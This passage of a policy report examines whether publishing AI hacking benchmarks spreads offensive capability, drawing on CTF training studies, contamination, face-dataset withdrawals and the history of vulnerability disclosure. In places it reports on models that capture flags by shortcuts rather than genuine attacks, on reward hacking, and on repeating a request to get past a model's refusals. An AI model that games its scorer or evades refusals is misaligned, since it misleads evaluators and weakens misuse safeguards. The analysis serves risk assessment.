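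Two open models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3, produced the 1,006 successful attempts. The team kept at most two per challenge so that easy ones would not dominate, and dropped those too long for their hardware, which left 486. They used these to fine-tune three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They then tested the models on 323 challenges from three CTF benchmarks, InterCode-CTF (high-school level), NYU CTF Bench (university level) and Cybench (professional level). The share of challenges solved at the first attempt rose by 5.6 percentage points for each of the two smaller models and by 9.9 points for the largest. Some later papers cite a gain of up to 11.6 points, but the original paper's table supports 9.9.

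The same researchers also trained models without running any challenges. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from 6,188 public write-ups covering 4,610 challenges. One copy of DeepSeek-V3 played a contestant who knew only the challenge. A second copy, which could read the write-up and the correct flag, played the computer. It made up plausible responses to the contestant's commands and gave small hints when the contestant got stuck. The researchers kept simulated attempts that reached the flag and passed several other checks, and trained on 9,464 of them.

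For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the two methods led to similar results:

| Challenges solved | Before training | After CTF-Dojo (486 real attempts) | After Cyber-Zero (9,464 simulated attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 65.9% | 83.5% | 82.4% |
| NYU CTF Bench | 4.7% | 10.4% | 13.5% |
| Cybench | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| All 323 | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

Real attempts were much more valuable per example, presumably because a simulation can get the result of a command wrong. But the simulated attempts show that a language model can recreate an exercise from a worked solution written for human readers. If such solutions are circulating, a benchmark publisher can't prevent training by keeping the servers and the scorer private.

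In both projects, the trained model slightly outperformed DeepSeek-V3, which solved 30.3% of the test challenges and had supplied some or all of the training examples. This is probably partly because the training data excluded the teacher's failed attempts. The trained models did not overtake the best commercial models of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 39.0% in the CTF-Dojo comparison. The experiments are good evidence that public challenges help smaller open models catch up, but they provide little evidence about whether such challenges improve the strongest models.

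### Rewards without a live system

Li, Suryanto and colleagues (2026) designed *KaliBench* for training from the start. Each of its 8,504 items pairs a request in plain English with the command that carries it out in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with a large collection of security tools. The scorer separately compares the tool name, options and other inputs in the model's command with the answer key, so a nearly correct answer earns partial credit. Because the scorer never runs the command, training needs no target computer.

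Making the answer key still required a live system. Li and colleagues had a language model write about 27,700 items from the tools' official manuals, and an early inspection found invented or misspelled options in more than half of the commands. They checked the items with another model, ran the commands in an isolated copy of Kali Linux, and reviewed suspicious cases by hand. Anyone who downloads the benchmark can train on the result without repeating this work.

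They set aside 5,000 items for testing and released the other 3,504 for training. They used the 3,504 to train an 8-billion-parameter security model, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. Its mean score rose from 71.7 to 79.2, close to the 80.2 scored by DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters. Fine-tuning took about 32 minutes on a single graphics processor and reinforcement learning about 17 hours.

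The mean combines three versions of the test, and the gain varied greatly between them. When the model had only the request, the share of commands it got completely right rose from 19.7% to 32.2%. When it also had the relevant manuals, its overall score slipped from 89.5 to 89.3, although it got slightly more commands completely right. Much of what it learned therefore seems to have been information it could have looked up.

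### Do the gains carry over?

Training on a benchmark matters most for dual-use research if it improves performance on tasks unlike those in the training set, but there is only limited evidence that it does.

CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero tested their models on challenges outside the training set. CTF-Dojo removed three challenges that appeared in the tests, and Cyber-Zero left out every write-up from the competitions that the tests drew on. The models had therefore learned something that worked on unfamiliar challenges. But every test challenge was still a CTF puzzle, in which somebody has planted a flaw and made sure that a contestant can find it, while real software may have no flaw that can be found. On Cybench, the professional-level test, the largest model improved from solving 2 of the 40 challenges to solving 7.

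KaliBench's test set is even closer to its training set, because the same process produced both. The test set covers 1,642 tools and the training set only 962, so the model was tested on at least 680 unfamiliar tools. The overall score combines familiar and unfamiliar tools, so it doesn't show how much the model improved on the unfamiliar ones.

Training in one field can also fail to help in a related one. Zhuo and colleagues tested two models that other researchers had trained to repair ordinary software. The larger solved 12.7% of the CTF challenges, against 23.2% for a general model of about the same size from the same family. The smaller solved none, mostly because it failed to follow the instructions. Its training may have damaged its general abilities, so its result isn't evidence that programming skill is useless in security.

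Training for defence may also improve attack skills. *Minerva* (2026) trained models on automatically checkable exercises for security analysts, such as matching a reported flaw to a standard category, and average scores rose across 12 security benchmarks. The researchers warn that scores on exploit-related tests may rise too, because a better understanding of flaws helps with both attack and defence. They treat such gains as a warning sign of dual use rather than a goal.

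Mastermind comes closest to real software and to the strongest models. Du and colleagues trained a small model to write short plans for reproducing a known flaw, which a larger model then carried out. They never changed the larger model itself. With GPT-5.5 as the larger model, the results on the 200 test tasks were:

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 23.5% |
| One attempt with the repair and other details of the flaw | 60.0% |
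| Up to eight independent attempts | 63.0% |
| Repeated attempts, using the scorer's feedback on earlier ones | 77.0% |
| Repeated attempts with feedback and the trained planner | 84.5% |

Most of the increase came from the scorer's feedback during the test, which requires no training. The trained planner added 15 solved tasks out of 200. It also raised two weaker models' scores by 12.5 and 15 points, so the gain with GPT-5.5 is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the researchers split CyberGym by task, not by software project, so flaws in the same program could appear in both training and testing. A stricter test would use projects excluded from the planner's training, or a different benchmark.

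### Learning the subject or learning the answers

A model's score may rise after training on benchmark content because the model is repeating memorised answers (contamination) or because it has become more capable. If it has become more capable, its score on fresh tasks will also rise.

A public benchmark can cause both contamination and learning, so its effects are hard to judge from its leaderboard. If a jump in scores comes mostly from contamination, the release advanced the capability less than it seems, but it also provides less of the reliable information that justified publishing it. If the jump comes mostly from learning, the scores are more trustworthy and the capability has really grown.

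Contamination can happen without any intent to train on the test. Developers train language models on vast collections of web text, which can easily include a benchmark's files, a contestant's write-up, or a forum thread that quotes an answer.

The most direct check for contamination is to compare old tasks with new ones. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study called CTFusion, in which agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in NYU CTF Bench, which anyone can download, but only 6.3% of those in live competitions. The live challenges may have been harder, so contamination may not explain the whole difference. In the same study, giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of the flags it submitted came from published solutions. Looking up an answer during a test is a separate problem from having trained on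 it, but open publication makes both possible.

To examine how agents got their flags, Milner and colleagues collected 1,435 attempts by six recent models on 240 public challenges and had two language models review the record of each attempt step by step. Depending on the benchmark, between 62% and 87% of the recovered flags followed a visible, genuine attack on the target. Counting only those flags lowered every model's score by 17% to 23% and changed the models' ranking.

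The remaining 13% to 38% includes cases where the flag was in plain view or the record didn't show how the agent had reached it, so the figure is not a contamination rate. Security researchers individually reviewed the 127 flags that first appeared in a model's own reasoning and concluded that the model had worked out 115 of them and recalled 9 from memory. Models therefore seem to recite flags rarely, at least in these tests. A model could still remember the method from a write-up and then carry it out properly, which would count as a genuine attack.

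A scorer that accepts shortcuts of this kind can spoil training as well as testing. Milner and colleagues point out that CTF-Dojo accepted an attempt as a good example if it produced the right flag, without checking how the model got it. If a quarter of the successes in a training set are shortcuts, the model will learn to look for shortcuts. CTF-Dojo changed the flag before each attempt where the challenge allowed it, which prevents a model from succeeding by memorising the flag but not from finding one that somebody left in the open. Xiaomi built several layers of defence against models that earn rewards without doing the task properly.

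### Canary strings and requests not to train

Some publishers try to keep their benchmarks out of training data by adding a canary string to every file. The string is a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else on the web, so developers preparing training data can search for it and discard any file that contains it. It also provides a rough test of whether a model has trained on the benchmark. If the model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on a file that contained it, but it may still have trained on the benchmark even if it fails.

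The method depends on the developer's cooperation, and it marks files rather than their content. Cyber-Zero started with contestants' own descriptions of the challenges, cleaned up the web pages, and used a language model to turn them into invented sessions. A marker in the original challenge files would be unlikely to survive the first of these steps, because a contestant who explains a challenge on a blog has no reason to copy the string. The researchers had to exclude material by competition to keep their tests clean.

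A canary string is also designed to prevent accidental training on the test. It can protect the accuracy of a score, but it offers very little to a publisher who is worried about models gaining the capability itself. A team that wants to train on hacking challenges can leave the filter off, or it can filter out the test and train on thousands of similar challenges, as Cyber-Zero did.

Publishers can ask people, in a benchmark's documentation or licence, not to train on it. It is hard to check whether developers comply, because most don't publish their training data. Academic papers give biased evidence, since researchers who ignored such a request would have good reason not to mention it.

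CTF-Dojo reports avoiding OpenAI and Anthropic models as teachers because of restrictions on using their output for training. It used DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder instead and still produced trained models. A request not to train on a benchmark seems likely to work the same way when there are good substitutes. It may redirect careful developers to other material without greatly reducing the amount of training.

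### What a free environment is worth to a developer

Large developers don't depend on public benchmarks, because they can build training environments themselves or pay others to do it. Xiaomi's training costs give some idea of the sums involved. It spent about $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger MiMo-V2.6 model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. For the larger model, 43.8% of the money went on running the model's attempts at tasks, 43.5% on updating the model and 12.7% on grading. These are computing costs, and the breakdown has no entry for building the tasks.

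For a company with a budget of this size, a free set of old CTF challenges saves a few weeks of work at most. A university group or a small firm may be unable to do the project without it. Training for KaliBench took less than a day on one graphics processor, so with the tasks already written, nearly anyone in the field could afford it.

The supply of free environments is also growing for other reasons. Xiaomi, for example, has released a selection with scorers and training software to make large-scale reinforcement learning easier to reproduce. As the supply grows, any single benchmark release makes up a smaller share of it. Hard, realistic tasks with a trustworthy scorer are still uncommon, so a benchmark like CyberGym probably saves developers more work than another collection of old competition puzzles does.

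## How open benchmarks spread a capability to new users

Developers who train on a released benchmark get a more capable model. The release can also help people who never train a model, because they can copy its files, run the software that comes with it, or read the scores.

### What a newcomer can take from a release

Benchmark files are often useful for something other than the original test. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) describes machine learning datasets as both specific tools and raw material for other purposes. One of its examples is DukeMTMC, a set of campus videos for testing whether software can follow people from one camera to the next. Other researchers wanted to test person re-identification, which means recognising someone again in a picture from a different camera. The original team had already marked where each person appeared,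 so these researchers could cut out the pictures they needed, apparently without any manual work. Filming and labelling new videos would have cost far more. Similarly, someone who couldn't have written a security benchmark's solution script can still run it, as with other public exploit code.

The harness and the baseline results save engineering work. A newcomer who downloads a harness doesn't have to work out, for example, what to do when the record of an attempt gets too long for the model to read. The newcomer can also use the baseline to check the installation, since something is probably wrong with the set-up if the same model scores far below the published figure.

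Published results can also show which settings matter. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research used hacking tests to measure a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can manage, counted in human working time. The time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget was ten million tokens instead of two million (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Anyone who reads this can get much more out of the same model by raising its token budget.

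A harness probably saves less work than it used to, because general-purpose coding agents now do most of what a harness does. The vulnerable servers and a scorer like MobileCybench's set of probes are harder to replace.

A benchmark score can help even someone who downloads nothing, by drawing attention to a capability. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) uses "attention hazard" for the risk that comes from drawing attention to a potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and an adversary doesn't know which would work best, so pointing to a few especially effective ones shortens the search. Bostrom's example is a public debate about defending against viral attacks, which may lead an adversary to think viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives.

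He uses a separate term, "idea hazard", for the risk from a general idea without the details. For example, proving that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, makes others more likely to succeed in copying it. Benchmark scores can create either hazard. The first success on a task that no system had solved proves that it can be done, while a table comparing twenty models directs attention to the best of them.

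The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) is a case of the second kind. It names GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the most capable hacking model that anyone could download at the time. It also reports that GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task on the tasks it solved reliably, and that repeating a request was enough to get past another model's occasional refusals. A criminal choosing a model could use all of this. The added risk is probably small, because the models are public and the criminal could test a few directly. Concealment also has risks, since Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

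### Four public sets of faces

Face recognition is the best-documented case of an open benchmark spreading a capability to new users. The University of Massachusetts released Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) in 2007, with about 13,000 photographs collected from news stories on the web. It tests how accurately a program can identify whether two photographs show the same person. Earlier sets had mostly contained photographs taken in laboratories, which are much easier to match.

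Three larger releases followed in 2016. Microsoft researchers built MS-Celeb-1M from about ten million web pictures of some 100,000 people. MegaFace, from the University of Washington, used photographs from Flickr to test whether a program could pick out one person among up to a million others. DukeMTMC consisted of video from eight cameras that filmed people walking across Duke University's campus.

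Companies took more interest in the LFW face recognition test as accuracy improved. The best accuracy on its easiest version rose from 84.5% in 2010 to 99.9% by 2021. Peng and colleagues checked archived copies of the LFW website and found that commercial systems produced 3 of the 38 results added before 2014 and 41 of the 49 added after 2016. They also found four commercial systems whose sellers advertised their LFW scores.

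A seller who quotes 99.9% gives a buyer a reason to think the product works, even if the buyer never sees the photographs. Withholding the files wouldn't prevent this, because sellers can also quote their results from NIST's face-recognition tests, which use secret images. In 2019, twelve years after the release, a disclaimer appeared on the LFW website saying that nobody should use the set to conclude that an algorithm is suitable for any commercial purpose. It noted that many groups were poorly represented in the photographs. By then, the site already listed most of the commercial results.

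The creators of DukeMTMC said they had never done research on face recognition and had not intended the videos for it. The dataset nevertheless became especially popular for person re-identification, which has obvious uses in surveillance. Its licence prohibited commercial use, but this did not rule out use by police forces or intelligence agencies, which are not commercial users.

### What happened after the withdrawals

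In 2019, an investigation by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace and reporting in the *Financial Times* drew attention to how researchers had collected such datasets and how others were using them. The creators of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC took both datasets offline that April. Peng and colleagues examined whether the removals had stopped people from using them.

Peng and colleagues chose three datasets from a list of 54 for face and person recognition. LFW was the second most cited overall, and the other two were the most cited of those their creators had withdrawn. They collected the papers that cited each dataset or something derived from it. Peng then read a sample of 946 papers to find out which had actually used the data.

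| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the set or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 | 7,732 |
| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 | 400 |
| Sampled papers that used the data | 179 | 114 | 152 |
| Derived datasets found | 8 | 7 | 20 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 | (not withdrawn) |

The samples for the two withdrawn datasets cover about a fifth of the papers. If they are representative, papers from 2020 contain roughly 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 370 of DukeMTMC. Research takes months to publish, so some of these projects must have begun before the withdrawal, but this is less likely for papers from late in the year. The true totals are probably higher, because Peng and colleagues had no systematic way to find every derived dataset.

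Much of the continued use comes from copies, so the creators could delete the original and still have almost no effect on the field. MS-Celeb-1M was still on two public download sites, and five derived datasets with its images remained available. Peng and colleagues found no surviving copy of the original DukeMTMC, but they found two derived datasets with its images. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same researchers counted at least 135 papers published after June 2019 that used the Duke data, at least 116 of them through a derived dataset.

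This is good evidence that taking files down doesn't work, but weaker evidence about what a clear request might achieve. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking the rules of the university's ethics board, but not on the dataset's website, which stopped working. Someone who downloaded a derived dataset in 2020 may not have known that anything was wrong. Conferences could also have refused papers that used the withdrawn data, but several of the most prestigious ones accepted them.

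### Adaptations and trained models

Peng and colleagues examined 41 derivatives of the three datasets, counting both new datasets and types of trained model. Of these, 21 made possible an application that raised new ethical concerns. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, a group added masks to the faces in LFW so that programs could learn to recognise people wearing them. LFW's creators could hardly have foreseen a pandemic in 2007, so a licence listing forbidden uses would not have covered this one. Seven derivatives added new labels to the pictures, such as gender, race or "attractiveness".

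Models trained on MS-Celeb-1M probably spread the capability further than the pictures did, because anyone who downloads one can use it to recognise faces at once. Someone with only the pictures still needs the knowledge and hardware to train a network. Peng and colleagues found 21 collections of such models on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and 20 were still available after the dataset was withdrawn.

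The licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited passing on the data or anything derived from it. Only 3 of the 21 collections kept the non-commercial condition, while the other 18 had licences that permitted commercial use. Peng and colleagues also read 14 online discussions about whether models trained on such datasets are legal to use in products. One participant wrote that more or less everyone assumes a dataset's licence does not apply to models trained on it, because the alternative would be extremely inconvenient. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, and they found no clear sign of commercial use of DukeMTMC. Still, a non-commercial condition offers little protection when most of the collections drop it.

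### From research papers to surveillance patents

Papers that use a dataset are still only papers. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues looked further along the path, in a study that *Nature* published in 2025. They traced which research on computer vision (software that interprets images) later fed into patents. The study covers more than 19,000 papers from one long-running conference and more than 23,000 patents, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*

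The number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, according to Nature Asia's summary of the results. Institutions in the United States and China produced far more of these papers than those in any other country. The researchers also closely read a random subset of 100 papers and patents and found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people. The papers often referred to people as "objects", which makes the surveillance uses harder to spot. Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, says that such language is used to normalise and even hide surveillance.

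The study is strong evidence that surveillance is not a rare or accidental use of this research, but it is weaker evidence about the role of benchmarks. A patent that builds on a paper may not depend on the paper's dataset, and many patented inventions are never built. "Data about people" also covers uses other than surveillance, such as detecting pedestrians for driverless cars. The field grew enormously between the 1990s and the 2010s, so a fivefold rise in the number of papers doesn't by itself mean that a larger share of the research went into surveillance.

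Both studies rely on public documents, so they provide the least evidence about the users that critics worry about most. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that has studied surveillance in the computer-vision literature, notes that publications leave out classified work and unpublished industry research. A security agency that trained a working system on MS-Celeb-1M, for example, would be unlikely to write a paper about it.

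### Spread without a date

The face datasets reached many people besides their creators, and kept reaching new users after the creators objected. This is strong evidence of spread, but it does not establish that surveillance systems arrived earlier than they would have without the datasets.

To establish that, somebody would have to estimate what users would have done without the public datasets. Facebook and Google could train on their own users' photographs, and many governments hold pictures of nearly every adult in the country. Developers like these used the public datasets mainly to compare results. A university group or a small firm had more to gain from them, but it could also have collected pictures from the web, as Microsoft's researchers did, or switched to another public dataset. Withdrawing one of several similar datasets might delay a determined user by a few weeks.

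The rise in LFW accuracy doesn't settle the question either. Deep learning dramatically improved all kinds of image recognition in the same years, and face recognition would surely have improved a good deal without LFW.

### A developer who is only months behind

The value of a release depends on how far behind the recipient is. The strongest AI models are generally closed, meaning that users can reach them only through the developer's service. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, lag behind them, and there are now fairly good estimates of the gap. The gap matters for misuse because the provider of a closed model can refuse requests, monitor customers and ban them. Once a model's parameters are public, users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't take the model back.

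Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a general index of capability. It found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October 2025, it had estimated the gap at three months.

The lag in hacking ability seems somewhat longer. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the open-weight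 models of January to September 2025.

Other estimates are similar. The lag was about 5.7 months in the Lyptus tests. In a newer estimate from October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a cybersecurity index. Epoch AI built the index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model constructs exploits. The difference from AISI's range is too small, and the tests too different, to conclude that the gap has widened again.

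These figures give the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched. They don't show how long it will take to match the newest closed model, and AISI cautions that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the big jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. An open model can also be four months behind on ordinary tasks and much further behind on the hardest ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was clearly better than GLM-5.2. But on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

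### Why a short lag cuts both ways

Suppose that closed models have some capability now and that open-weight developers will match it after $L$ months. Suppose also that a benchmark, once public, shortens this wait by a fraction $f$. The release then brings the capability to everyone sooner by

$$f \times L \text{ months}, \quad \text{with } 0 \le f \le 1.$$

If the benchmark shortens the wait by a tenth, the gain is about 12 days for a lag of four months and three weeks for a lag of seven months. A benchmark can't bring the date forward by more than the lag, even if it supplies everything the followers lack. The value of $f$ is unknown, but it seems unlikely to be large for a company like Z.ai, which has skilled staff and can learn from published methods and the output of stronger models.

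Withholding the benchmark only delays followers by the same 12 days or three weeks, after which they have the capability anyway. The delay can still help. AISI regards the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get an equally good model without safeguards. An extra three weeks would let some maintainers finish their repairs.

The calculation applies only to capabilities that closed models already have. A benchmark may also help the leading developers, in which case both they and their followers would reach new capabilities sooner. The lag would stay at four months, so a short, stable lag is consistent with benchmarks either speeding up the entire field or having no effect. Bostrom makes a similar point about weapons, suggesting that a leading country may be unable to keep secrets more than about one generation ahead of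 its rivals. If so, inventing new generations faster doesn't increase its lead and only brings both sides to more destructive weapons earlier.

The estimates also describe the most advanced open-weight developers, and most potential misusers are much further behind. A small criminal group can't train a competitive model and may lack the hardware to run the largest ones, so a working harness or a set of solution scripts could save it a larger share of the effort than it would save Z.ai. But Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. If the group can then download a model that carries out the attack on request, it will no longer need the scripts, and the benchmark will have helped it mainly in the months before.

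## What open tests and exploit code have done in software security

Security researchers were arguing about whether to publish material that attackers could use long before anyone built a benchmark for AI agents. A researcher who finds a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use, has two main options: tell everyone at once (full disclosure), or tell the software's vendor first and the public later (limited disclosure). Supporters of full disclosure argue that publicity pushes the vendor to release a patch (a correction to the code) and lets users test and protect their systems while they wait. Critics reply that attackers read the same announcement. Also publishing an exploit, a program or input that uses the flaw to break in, raises the stakes because people can run it without understanding how it works.

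### Faster patches and earlier attacks

There is fairly good evidence that publicly disclosing a vulnerability makes vendors patch it sooner. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues combined records from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, and SecurityFocus, a security website. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. If a vendor's chance of releasing a patch were the same every day, these figures would mean that the average wait fell from about 50 days to 21. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), reports an effect of about the same size.

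Shape of Code (2016), a blog that reanalyses software data, plotted this study's raw data on how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 went without a patch. The curve did not fit the popular belief that public disclosure gets flaws fixed sooner. One possible reason is that researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix those first anyway. The estimate of 137% therefore depends on how well the statistical model adjusts for differences between the two groups of flaws.

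Full disclosure also brings attacks forward. Ransbotham and Mitra (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws disclosed fully with flaws disclosed in a limited way. They used 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms' intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of known attacks. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to course notes from Temple University. After full disclosure, a first attack was more likely on any given day, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms. Attacks also ended sooner, so the total number was about the same. Ransbotham and Mitra infer in LSE Business Review that firms had put countermeasures in place earlier, so attackers moved on to other flaws. Their earlier paper, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), which also analyzed alerts from 960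 firms, found slightly fewer attacks after immediate disclosure.

The alerts count attempted attacks and don't measure damage. An attempt does more harm in the first week, when few firms have protected themselves, than a year later, so the same number of attacks can do different amounts of damage. Ransbotham and Mitra also found that full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when researchers were reporting many flaws at once. They suggest that attackers may deliberately focus on these periods, when defenders are overstretched. If AI agents start to find flaws in bulk, the number of reports could stay that high all the time.

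Researchers who discover a vulnerability can tell everyone, tell only the vendor, or sell the discovery to a company that can protect its customers and inform the vendor before the public hears about it. Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, in *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, examined two years of alerts and found that disclosure through such companies reduced the risk and spread of exploitation and the number of attempts.

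A patch gives attackers information too, because they can compare the old code with the new to see what the vendor changed. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2007), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase With Vulnerability Disclosure?*, found that patched flaws attracted more attacks on average than secret flaws or unpatched public ones. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, but patching a secret one caused a spike that gradually faded.

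A patch protects only the people who install it, which weakens the common reassurance that security benchmarks contain only flaws that vendors have already patched. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6*, a report by the security research firm Cyentia, estimates that organisations take about a month after a patch comes out to fix half of their vulnerable systems. CyberGym's minimum of three months between patch and benchmark therefore gives most well-run organisations time to update, but many other systems will still be exposed.

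### How published exploit code changes the odds

The first report in the same series, Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction*, found exploit code for 23% of published vulnerabilities and observed attacks on 2%. Attackers were seven times as likely to use a flaw if exploit code existed. Let $q$ be the chance of an attack on a flaw without exploit code. Then

$$0.23 \times 7q + 0.77q = 0.02$$

so $q$ is about 0.8%, and the chance for a flaw with exploit code is about 5.9%. Publishing an exploit is therefore a serious warning sign, but about 94% of the flaws with exploit code had no observed attack.

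The sevenfold difference isn't all due to the publication of exploit code. A severe flaw in a popular program attracts both people who write exploits for research and people who break into computers for money, so published exploits and attacks would be correlated even if criminals never used the published code. Cyentia also found that detected attacks jumped fivefold when exploit code came out. That timing makes coincidence less likely, but half of all exploits appear within two weeks of the vulnerability's publication, so the effects of the two announcements are often hard to separate.

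*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that estimates the probability that a software flaw will be attacked within twelve months of disclosure, so that organisations can decide which flaws to fix first. A later version forecasts attacks over the next 30 days and, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), considers publicly available exploit code along with the vendor, the age of the flaw and mentions of it online. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) describes a commercial scoring system that also checks for public exploit code. Defenders evidently find this code informative, but it can help predict attacks without causing them, so its use in forecasts doesn't show how many attacks would disappear if nobody published it.

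The order of publication is a better test. According to Cyentia's sixth report, attacks come 47 days earlier on average when exploit code appears before the patch. Attackers then have the advantage in 12 of the 15 months the report tracks, compared with 9 in the usual case.

This shift may have occurred because the exploit helped attackers start earlier, or because it helped security companies recognise attacks they would previously have missed. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction V7* set out to test both explanations, and whether early exploit code makes organisations repair their systems sooner. Cyentia's summary of the report concludes that releasing exploits before patches harms defenders, and puts the shift at 98 days.

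Kenna's estimate doubled from one report to the next, so it isn't very precise. Kenna also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sold software for managing vulnerabilities. But the direction is plausible, and it matches what Ransbotham and Mitra found about timing. Publishing an exploit before a patch is hard to defend unless the vendor refuses to act. There is much less evidence against publishing one afterwards, which is what security benchmarks do when they include working exploits for old flaws.

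### When nobody can write a patch

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that AI researchers took their views on publication from the dispute over disclosing software flaws without checking whether those views fit AI. In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared a flood of fake text. It described the staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics of the delay used the same analogy. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two Brown University students who replicated GPT-2, pointed out that researchers often delay disclosing a software flaw by only about a month. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers needed access to such models to guard against misuse, as in security research.

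Shevlane and Dafoe ask how much a publication helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little from knowledge they would have found anyway or can't apply. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Publishing an original idea mostly helps experts who hadn't thought of it, while publishing finished code helps people who couldn't have written it.

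Defenders gain from publication if it makes more people look for a solution, a good solution exists, and that solution is easy to distribute. Software flaws fit these conditions well. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines.

Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix than flaws in software. In 2003 a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He wrote that the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system with one that had no master key. Shevlane and Dafoe expect many AI misuses to be even harder to fix, because they exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no software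 update can change. Software might detect the fake voice, but someone would have to monitor calls and deal with false alarms, and attackers can train their systems to evade a detector.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will harm security more often than publishing software flaws does. The paper leaves out other benefits of open science, so a release that is bad for security could still be worthwhile overall.

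Advocates of openness argue that malicious actors will build their own systems regardless. Rowan Zellers and his colleagues at the University of Washington made this argument when they published Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that others could study and detect it. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that the argument holds for the most capable states but not for everyone else. They also think researchers should ask which policy they would want the whole field to follow, and ignore the possibility that another group will soon publish the same thing. This test is a good answer to the Cybench team's appeal to precedent when deciding what the field should do, but it is less convincing about the effect of a single release, since withholding a benchmark that has a close substitute achieves little.

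Hacking benchmarks also fit their argument less well than fake voices do, because the target is software and the defence is usually a patch. But a benchmark also helps people improve at hacking, and patches don't undo that improvement. Maintainers have fixed all 1,507 flaws in CyberGym, but an agent that got better by practising on them can still look for new ones. Defenders then have the advantage only if they can find and repair new flaws faster than attackers can use them.

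### DARPA's contests for machines that repair software

DARPA has run two public contests to automate this kind of defence. In the first, the Cyber Grand Challenge (2014 to 2016), machines found, exploited and patched flaws without human help. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the winning entry in the second contest, calls the first a proof of concept on a contrived computer architecture. The programs used in the first contest were simplified, and a system that handled them well could still fail on ordinary software. DARPA published these programs, and the security company Trail of Bits later adapted them to run on common operating systems, where researchers could use them to test flaw-finding tools.

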